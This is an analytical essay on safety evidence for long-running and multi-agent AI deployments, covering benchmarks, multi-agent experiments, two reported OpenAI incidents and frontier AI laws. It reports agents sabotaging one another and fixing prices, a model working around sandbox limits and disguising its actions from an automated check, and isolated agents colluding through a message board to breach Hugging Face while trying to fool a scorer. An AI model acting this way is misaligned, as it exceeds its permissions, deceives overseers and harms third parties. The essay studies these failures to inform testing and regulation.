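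Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing what a long history does to an agent. In one type of attack, they planted false entries in the agent's record of earlier conversations, such as one showing it had already paid with somebody else's account. Every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 then broke the rules more than half the time. The researchers conclude that agents tend to value consistency with their past over safety constraints. An agent that works for a month writes its own history, so one early lapse might make later ones more likely. The experiment is only suggestive, because they chose the false entries to cause failures.

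### The same scenarios at four and ten turns

Jia and colleagues directly tested whether longer runs are less safe. Using five models, they ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same for each pair. They included extra scenarios for two kinds of failure that they expected to depend on length. In long-horizon instability, errors build up over several steps and the agent skips the checks that would catch them. In objective drift, the agent gradually swaps its goal for another, as when it recommends a premium headset to a buyer who asked for a cheap one.

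| Kind of failure | Scenarios | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Fourteen other kinds | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |

The rise from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent therefore comes from six scenarios. The reported *p*-value of 0.031 implies that six went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way, which is fairly good evidence that the extra turns mattered. Across all 180 scenarios, the *p*-value of 0.035 implies that changes went both ways, with 17 scenarios becoming unsafe and six becoming safe. Extra turns can't undo an unsafe action, so those six reversals probably show how much outcomes vary between runs of the same scenario.

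Objective drift did not change at all, although it is closer than instability to the gradual drift people worry about in long deployments. A test with thirty-five scenarios could easily miss a small effect, but the researchers had expected one.

A higher failure rate in longer runs also doesn't show that agents become less reliable as a run goes on. In one group of runs, 62.9 per cent failed within four turns. If the failure rate per turn had stayed constant, about 92 per cent would have failed within ten turns, but only 80 per cent did. Across all 180 scenarios, a constant rate would give 76 per cent, but only 49 per cent failed. The failure rate per turn seems to have fallen, perhaps because the scenarios with no failure in the first four turns were the easy ones, or because some conversations ended before the tenth turn.

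Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from the main test and found that 55 per cent went wrong within the first two turns. So did eight of the 14 cases of long-horizon instability, and the most common cause in those cases was pressure from the simulated user.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Pairs of people labelled 160 of the four-turn runs and agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. Their individual labels matched those of GPT-5.4, the benchmark's main judge, 78 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 also played the user and was one of the five models compared.

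SAGE's comparison is a good reason to run longer tests, but it provides very little evidence about how agents would behave over weeks of work. An agent that takes one action a minute takes 43,200 in a month, over 4,000 times the ten turns allowed in the longer SAGE runs. Ten turns also fit easily into a model's working memory, so the test can't show whether an agent forgets its limits once the early instructions are far behind it. The simulated user presses for a shortcut in every message, which few real users would do for a month, so SAGE could overstate the risk from pressure.

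### Why raising the limit is not enough

A researcher could raise SAGE's limit from ten turns to 10,000 by changing one setting, but the agent would run out of things to do. A scenario about one building permit ends when the agent closes the permit or refuses to, and LPS-Bench allows 100 steps for a ticket booking that takes 12 tool calls. These benchmarks lack a month's worth of realistic work, with rules that stay in force throughout and regular opportunities to break them.

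A supply of tasks for a long test is harder to build than a short scenario. Chen and colleagues used simulated tools partly because building a working application for every new task would make their benchmark costly to expand. The simulated permit office in SAGE has to be convincing for only four turns, but in a month-long test it would have to keep track of thousands of changes and respond sensibly to all of them. This somewhat supports the view that a lack of environments holds back research on the long-horizon premise. A real code base with a long list of small repairs would avoid much of the problem, because the code itself records the agent's changes.

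Researchers have also chosen breadth over length. The main SAGE test consisted of 25,728 runs, totaling up to about 103,000 turns. The same number of turns would cover about a hundred runs of a thousand turns each, although later turns in a long run take more compute because the model processes a longer history. Breadth makes sense for a benchmark that covers 16 kinds of failure. It also produces a large table comparing 12 models, so the choice is consistent with publication incentives, but there is no evidence that those incentives caused it.

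Even the short tests need more repetition. In the main LPS-Bench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in 94 per cent of prompt-injection cases, in which a malicious user tries to override the agent's rules. When Chen and colleagues reran ten of the original cases for a side experiment, it behaved safely in 20 per cent. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The ten cases may have been unusually hard, or the runs may have differed in some way. Either way, a company shouldn't base a safety case on a single run of a benchmark.

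### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Small groups of agents are easier to test. In August 2026, Anthropic published the full results of its experiment with conflicting goals, based on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Three instances of the same model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Each had to convert a program on a fourth machine to a different programming language, and started with no information about the others. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

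With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic then sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. One agent could win by force, locking the others out, all but one could give up, or all three could agree on a truce. Some conflicts never ended.

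The newer models were much more likely to end these conflicts peacefully. Runs with Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. With 120 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Mythos 5 figure is roughly 94 to 99.5 per cent, so chance does not explain the difference between the models. In many of the peaceful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a background program wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

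Counting truces overstates safety, however, because a truce describes only how a run ended. Agents in many of those runs had already attacked each other, and some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before relenting. The safety case for the fifty coding agents would need evidence on how often agents start to sabotage, how much damage they do and whether a monitor would stop them in time.

Some truces were also a problem because the agents made a decision that belonged to people. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to find out which language performed best. The agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the other two agents gave up what their users had asked for.

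Outsiders could have used this design. It needs virtual machines, a shared program and a coding agent that anyone can buy. One run uses 12 agent-hours, which cost about $640 at the rate derived from OpenAI's list prices, so twenty runs would cost less than $13,000. A lack of test environments is therefore a weak explanation for the shortage of short multi-agent studies, at least since capable coding agents went on sale.

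### Failures that a test of one agent would miss

Anthropic's other experiments support the worry that instances of one model fail together. When 30 agents started on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another trial, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models, but the software company's fifty instances would share the same history and model.

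The company also tested whether agents would fix prices, much as in the example of the two filling stations. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

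Anthropic has thus published a test for collusion that makes its own product look bad. This shows that the topic isn't off limits to companies, although a single post doesn't refute Critch's expectation that they would neglect collusion.

Perhaps the clearest comparison between one agent and several comes from a task in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that, combined, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of 400 trials, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Mythos 5 groups reached about 85 per cent.

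This is good evidence that a model's performance alone doesn't predict how a group of its instances will perform. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader conclusion that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from individual alignment. Mythos 5 did best in this test and almost always reached a truce in the conflict test, so progress on single models may be helping groups too. Researchers would have to test several more generations of models to find out whether that continues.

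Anthropic also tested larger groups, but mainly to see whether they could do useful work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The games were poor with every model, but the agents coordinated differently depending on the model. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that were never merged into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively in the same files and still merged most of their changes.

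Agents that keep apart could be safer, because they rarely touch the same file and so have fewer chances to expose customer records between them. A company that wants its agents to work together will prefer agents like those running Sonnet 5, and will then rely more on the multi-agent premise.

In a separate search for software vulnerabilities, 45 cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. The two methods were roughly equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched, but they found only 12 of the same flaws. Results like these give companies a reason to deploy groups of agents and to build environments to test them in. The virtual machines, shared forum and common code store that Anthropic used for the game would work just as well for studying sabotage. Product priorities may therefore determine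 when a company builds its test environments, even if its safety researchers use them later.

All these experiments were short. The 80-agent trial tested a group larger than the software company's fleet, but it lasted twelve hours, less than 2 per cent of a month, so it does not show how such a group behaves in its third week.

### Simulated years and system cards

Vending-Bench Arena, an accelerated test environment from the company Andon Labs, has several agents make many decisions over a simulated year. Each agent runs its own vending machine in competition with the others and is scored on the money it makes. This score can reward the wrong behaviour, which limits its use as safety evidence. For example, agents that fix prices may all earn more, as Anthropic's pricing experiment suggests. Researchers could use the same environment to test safety by adding a second score that counts collusion,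 fraud and broken promises.

Having a test environment doesn't ensure that developers report results from it. The Cooperative AI Foundation found in August 2026 that few system cards include multi-agent tests. Developers may have run such tests and published the results elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its experiments in a research post. But a customer deciding whether to run fifty instances will probably consult the system card, and needs to know how often a group broke its limits as well as how well it completed its tasks.

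### What the AI Village can and cannot show

The AI Village, a project run outside the large AI companies, has kept several agents working together for more than a year. Each agent has its own computer, they talk in a group chat, and the public can watch. The organisers set goals such as raising money for charity. So groups outside the large companies can run long multi-agent studies. However, the project is weak evidence that its agents are safe, because it was not designed as a controlled experiment.

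Suppose the agents began to ignore instructions in the sixth month. The cause might be their long history, but it could also be a new goal, a new model in the group or a confusing message in the chat. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison group, such as fresh agents that take on the same goal on the same day. If only the long-running agents misbehaved, the length of the run would be the most likely cause.

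There is also only one Village, so even a year without a serious failure would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent for year-long runs. Counting the year as 12 separate months lowers the upper bound to 22 per cent a month, but the months are not independent, because the agents carry over their files, habits and mistakes.

A safety study must also define failure before it starts. Observers of an open-ended project tend to remember the strangest episodes and may overlook an agent that quietly used a password it shouldn't have. With a written list of breaches, two reviewers could compare their judgments of the same records, as the people who labelled the SAGE runs did.

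The records can still suggest failures that nobody has thought to test. A small organisation could also run five copies of such a project for a month, with the same goals and a fixed list of breaches. Five runs without a breach would still be consistent with a monthly failure rate of up to 45 per cent, so the study could reveal only common problems. But if half of all such groups broke their limits within a month, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one breach among the five runs.

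## Two OpenAI incidents of 2026 and the premises they contradicted

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported two failures that bear on the long-horizon and multi-agent premises. In the first, a model built to work alone for long periods went beyond its limits during internal use. In the second, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then changed how it trains, tests and monitors its models, and this response is evidence of what a company does about a neglected premise after the premise fails.

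### The model that kept trying

OpenAI had built the first model for internal use. The model could work for very long periods without help and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behavior.

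In one internal test, the model had instructions to report its results only on a company channel. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results openly, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on outside access, found one and posted its work. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating, so OpenAI's agent had influenced that company's test.

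In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. An automated check blocked it, so it disguised what it was doing and told the user it was avoiding the check.

These cases show that a persistent agent can undermine the premise that it cannot get out of its sandbox. They don't show a model's standards slipping over several weeks, since an hour is too short for that. Suppose each escape attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. A model that gives up after three attempts escapes about 0.3 per cent of the time, while one that makes 700 attempts escapes about half the time. The software company in the earlier example gave its sandbox premise a probability of 0.99. If it based that figure on tests of a model that gave up easily, it can infer little from it about a more persistent model.

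OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reads the whole record of a session and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

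That judgement looks generous. One action the monitor missed was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried to enter other employees' machines without a good reason. A safety case has to account for the damage such actions could have done, even when luck prevented it. OpenAI also gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the monitor improved. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

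### How agents under test came to work together

Meanwhile, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In early July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task in isolation. The tests relied on the premise that separate instances act independently. This mattered for safety, because isolated agents can't pool what they discover, and for the results, because a score is supposed to measure what one agent can do.

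The agents found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal server that supplied them with software. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

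The agents had the fairly modest aim of learning enough about the automated scorer to fool it, since many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They misunderstood how the scorer worked, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their effort did not improve their scores. But Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with plenty of time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

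OpenAI's chronology shows that the problem was two months old by then:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | |
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents brought down the shared server | The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the board |
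| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face |

### Whether the group corrupted its members

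Anderson doubts that meeting each other made well-behaved agents go wrong, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat.

OpenAI's figures support him. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a task outside that group. The board mainly attracted stuck agents, which were the most likely to be looking for a shortcut.

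The investigation found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. This figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary agent would follow a crowd, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of a single research model, so they may have reacted alike because they had the same training, and would perhaps have done so without any encouragement.

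Some evidence also suggests that the agents influenced one another. One agent correctly hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. It is hard to know how typical these single episodes are. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they warn that the resulting summaries may make the group look better coordinated than it was.

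To separate the two explanations, researchers could give several hundred instances an impossible task and let a random half read a mock message board on which other agents propose to cheat. If both halves cheated equally often, the board would matter mainly as a meeting place. The experiment would need only short runs and no real target.

Either result would contradict the independence premise, since agents that fail together because of a shared weakness aren't independent. Blocking messages between a company's fifty instances would not remove that weakness.

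The breach happened without OpenAI's monitoring, so it is weak evidence about how agents behave with normal safeguards. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled the monitoring for these tests. OpenAI describes a gap in coverage instead, saying that its monitors "did not run" on the tests and that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

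OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is less convincing because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve that monitoring. A monitor that detects an attack its designers have studied may not detect a new one.

### What people had foreseen

Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could combine or collude, and so develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member had. Anderson cites this warning and earlier work on rogue swarms, and concludes that everything that happened had been anticipated.

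He is right about the general kind of failure, but nobody can tell from a warning that agents might collude which models will do it, when, or how. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The result surprised even a specialist. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

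Still, the general warning was specific enough to suggest a test. A company that launches thousands of agents and relies on their isolation can ask some of them to try to contact the others. The company doesn't need to predict which route they might use, because the agents look for one during the test.

The 2025 warning has little bearing on the first incident, which involved one model, but others had anticipated parts of that incident. Clymer and colleagues had proposed lengthening runs gradually because behaviour might change, and researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI recalls an agent from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's evaluations had not shown how much effort a persistent model would put into getting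 around an obstacle.

Before the Hugging Face tests, OpenAI had already seen the first model work its way out of a sandbox, paused access and built a monitor for long sessions. Yet it then gave a highly persistent research model a set of tasks, many of them apparently impossible, with reduced safeguards and no such monitor running. The size and organisation of the group in July were new, but OpenAI could not have been surprised by the attempt to get out.

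### Oversight, incentives or difficulty

The evidence of a simple oversight is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One internal team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

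The cost of monitoring may have contributed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Some rationing of this kind is reasonable, but the monitoring didn't cover tests in which OpenAI asked models to attack software and deliberately reduced their safeguards. Reducing refusals in such a test makes sense because refusals hide what a model can do, but that is not a reason to leave out a monitor that only watches.

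The order of OpenAI's research fits Critch's argument that companies would pay for cooperation between agents before they paid for research on collusion. OpenAI was already training some agents to delegate work and communicate, which is useful in a product. It did not report building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents until after the breach. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of the training in delegation and communication, but it limited the outside investigation to seven questions, none of them about how the behaviour arose in training.

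Difficulty explains why the isolation failed, since no developer can find every flaw in its software. It also explains why the incident took so long to understand. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days. But difficulty does not explain well why the premise received so little attention. A team needed no special method to notice in May that agents were leaving messages, and within months of the breach OpenAI was regularly testing whether isolated agents could communicate. The question was not premature by then either, because the company was already training agents to work in groups.

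### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It moved an undisclosed number of staff to security, safety and alignment. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

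OpenAI also changed its research programme. In August, it listed "multi-agent alignment" and "alignment over long tasks" among the areas it was accelerating. It was building training environments in which agents must stay within their original task even after encountering persuasive peers or exposed passwords. It was also extending its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. The company's plans therefore explicitly covered both neglected premises within about six weeks of the breach, but it had published no measure of how well the training worked.

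A smaller incident tested the new controls on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured service and used it to question a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection was far quicker than in July, when eleven days passed between the creation of the second message board and the security alert, but the system for stopping a run still didn't work as planned. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

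**Safety cases for training.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Several senior leaders would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews would reflect this.

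That last proposal is meant to change incentives. A research leader whose reviews depend only on finished models has little reason to spend a month checking a premise that is probably true. The proposal doesn't prove that such incentives caused the July failure, but OpenAI evidently thinks they affect how much safety work gets done.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. So they would not have applied to staff use of the long-running model, and they would not apply to a customer running fifty agents for a month.

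At about the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describe a model that was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The second fault resembles the first incident, but this time OpenAI found it in tests and acted before release. But customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so the decision also served the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as a normal choice not to ship a model that would have been bad for users.

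OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a rebuilt system in which advanced models train without live internet access. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, the models found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The independence premise was still not fully true, but OpenAI learned this from its own test. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the repairs.

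By 18 November, such tests were running continuously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety cases as a process already in use and reports that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. This partly fills the gap left by the September guidelines. But a test of isolation can't support the multi-agent premise when agents are supposed to interact, as the software company's fifty instances are.

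*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by the company, describes the latest proposal. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability because, according to the summary, a lab that holds back alone risks losing ground to competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Better monitoring would have helped in both incidents, but this check would not directly measure whether a model keeps to its limits for a month or whether its copies stay independent.

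### Whether limited use is a good way to learn

OpenAI concluded from the first incident that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to pause. The incident supports this fairly well. Few people would have thought to test whether a model would spend an hour looking for a way to publish its results, but once staff had seen it happen, they could write the test. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that models that did better on the evaluations it built from real incidents behaved more safely in later use. If so, the lessons carried over to new tasks.

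The objection is that this method lets researchers study a premise only after its failure has harmed someone. The method works best when the first failure is small, quickly noticed and reversible. The first incident came close to meeting these conditions, although OpenAI could not take back what other contestants had already read. The Hugging Face breach did not come close. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and it had announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

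Learning from failure also requires sharing the lesson with everyone who needs it. OpenAI did not apply what it had learned from the long-running model to the tests that led to the breach. A developer can also learn the wrong lesson if it doesn't know the cause of a failure. When the security team rebuilt the server, it removed the message board but not the agents' tendency to make one. METR has therefore called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would reliably address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI excluded both questions. An investigation that covers them could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

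Limited use is hard to replace as a way of finding failures that nobody has imagined. But that is a much weaker reason to leave a premise untested when researchers have already explained how it could fail. OpenAI's later tests were a safer way to learn about the independence premise. Its agents attacked isolated copies of its own systems, so they could expose a failure without breaking into anyone else's.

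## What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

OpenAI did not regularly test whether its isolated agents could communicate until after a group of them had broken into another company. A law could require such tests before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists collusion between AI systems among the matters a developer must consider. One proposed reason for the neglect of the two premises, that no regulator asks for evidence on them, is therefore false if taken literally. It is less clear whether the Code obliges anyone to test for collusion.

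### Four legal texts

The Code's Safety and Security chapter explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Following the Code is voluntary because developers may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

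California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

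New York's RAISE Act "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the third to use the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws therefore probably have no clause on interaction between AI systems or on how long a system runs, like California's.

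| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the law behind it | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enacted; first audits due from 2028 |
| Interaction between AI systems | Lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination as sources of risk | No clause | Probably no clause | Probably no clause |
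| Long autonomous operation | Lists autonomy and long-horizon planning as sources of risk; test budgets must allow for long runs | No clause | Probably no clause | Probably no clause |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required until the model leaves the market | Incident reports, normally within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports, within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Internal use | Allowed only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Framework must cover it; summaries to the state, normally every three months | Probably as in California | Framework must cover it; periodic summaries |

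The 72-hour limit comes from a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, and the Illinois rules on internal use from the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

The Code's safety chapter and SB 53 place their duties on companies that develop models. A software company that runs fifty coding agents for a month has no duties under either, although it is the company relying on the two premises.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many of the failures that could make the premises false. It covers a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Agents that broke into another company could meet this definition if they did enough damage.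 The two agents in the missing login example probably couldn't, however much damage followed, because each did what its user asked. The price-fixing agents at the filling stations would fall outside it too, because each overcharge is small and no single incident causes the loss.

The American laws go further than the European Code on internal use. A model that a company never sells can still cause a catastrophe, and California requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk. But these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so even one with good evidence on long runs would not help outside researchers. The European Code requires a developer to complete its full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. A model that stays inside the company, as OpenAI's long-running model did at first, might never trigger that requirement,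 although lighter tests apply throughout its life.

### What considering collusion involves

The European Commission's Code requires every developer that follows it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also list other possible risks, examine their nature and sources, and decide which are "systemic". These sources include collusion and conflict with other AI systems.

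Suppose the developer of the filling station agents follows this process. The Code gives economic security as an example of what a risk might threaten, so the developer could list price-fixing as a risk, with collusion as its obvious source. It then has to decide whether the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. It could answer that much simpler pricing programs already seem to collude, so the risk isn't specific to advanced AI. If the Commission's AI Office accepts this answer, the developer describes its reasoning in a report without testing for the risk.

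If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it must then evaluate the model, work out how the harm could arise, estimate its probability and severity, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers must therefore consider collusion because it is named as a source of risk, but whether they must also produce evidence depends largely on their own earlier judgement.

Collusion can also be relevant to one of the four compulsory risks, large cyberattacks. A developer has to write scenarios for how such an attack might happen. After the Hugging Face breach, it would be hard to defend a set of scenarios in which agents never share what they discover.

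The Code's rules for evaluations come closer to addressing the long-horizon premise. Tests must match the way the developer expects people to use the model, including which tools it can access, and testers must have enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel runs and repeats. A developer that sells agents for month-long jobs would struggle to defend two-hour tests under these rules. However, the Code doesn't define "sufficiently long", and it suggests that 20 business days are enough for most evaluations, including design and analysis. That is about 28 calendar days, which is too short for even a single 30-day run.

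### From a duty to a research budget

A legal duty affects a research team's work in several steps. The law makes a company responsible for a risk, and a regulator then expects a certain kind of evidence about that risk. The company looks for a test that can supply the evidence and sets aside staff and computing for it. If the existing tests are inadequate, some of those resources may go into developing a better one.

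For biological weapons, these steps connect fairly well. The Code requires companies to assess the risk, and there are already accepted kinds of test, such as trials that measure how much a model helps a novice. So a manager who has to report to the AI Office knows roughly which tests to buy.

For drift over a month of work, these steps fail when the company looks for a test. The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, beyond ordinary best practice. If nobody has published a way to measure drift over a month, the forefront may be a test of ten turns. A developer that runs one has arguably done its duty and has no legal reason to fund a better method. SB 53 has a similar weakness because it requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices,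 but the developer has nothing to incorporate until somebody agrees on a standard.

The same wording allows research to create a legal demand. Anthropic has published its experiment with three agents in conflict, and the AI Office could reasonably ask other developers why they have done nothing comparable. A charity that pays for one convincing public test might raise the standard for every developer that follows the Code. But a company that publishes a demanding test may also have to pass it. That is a reason to keep such tests private, though not an overwhelming one, since Anthropic still published its experiment.

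Some provisions favor companies that know less about their models' risks. Under the Code, a new model can skip outside evaluation if it is at least as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks and have no known differences, such as in its tendencies, that could materially increase the risk. A developer that has never measured drift knows of no difference in drift, so it would lose the exemption only if there were other reasonable grounds for concern. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule is sensible, but it makes claiming that a fleet is safe for a month legally riskier than claiming nothing.

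Other parts of the Code could greatly help outside researchers. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model. This could remove computing costs, the largest expense in a study of month-long runs. Developers also can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The benefit depends on what the AI Office counts as adequate, since access for a few hundred short tests would be far cheaper to provide than access for month-long runs.

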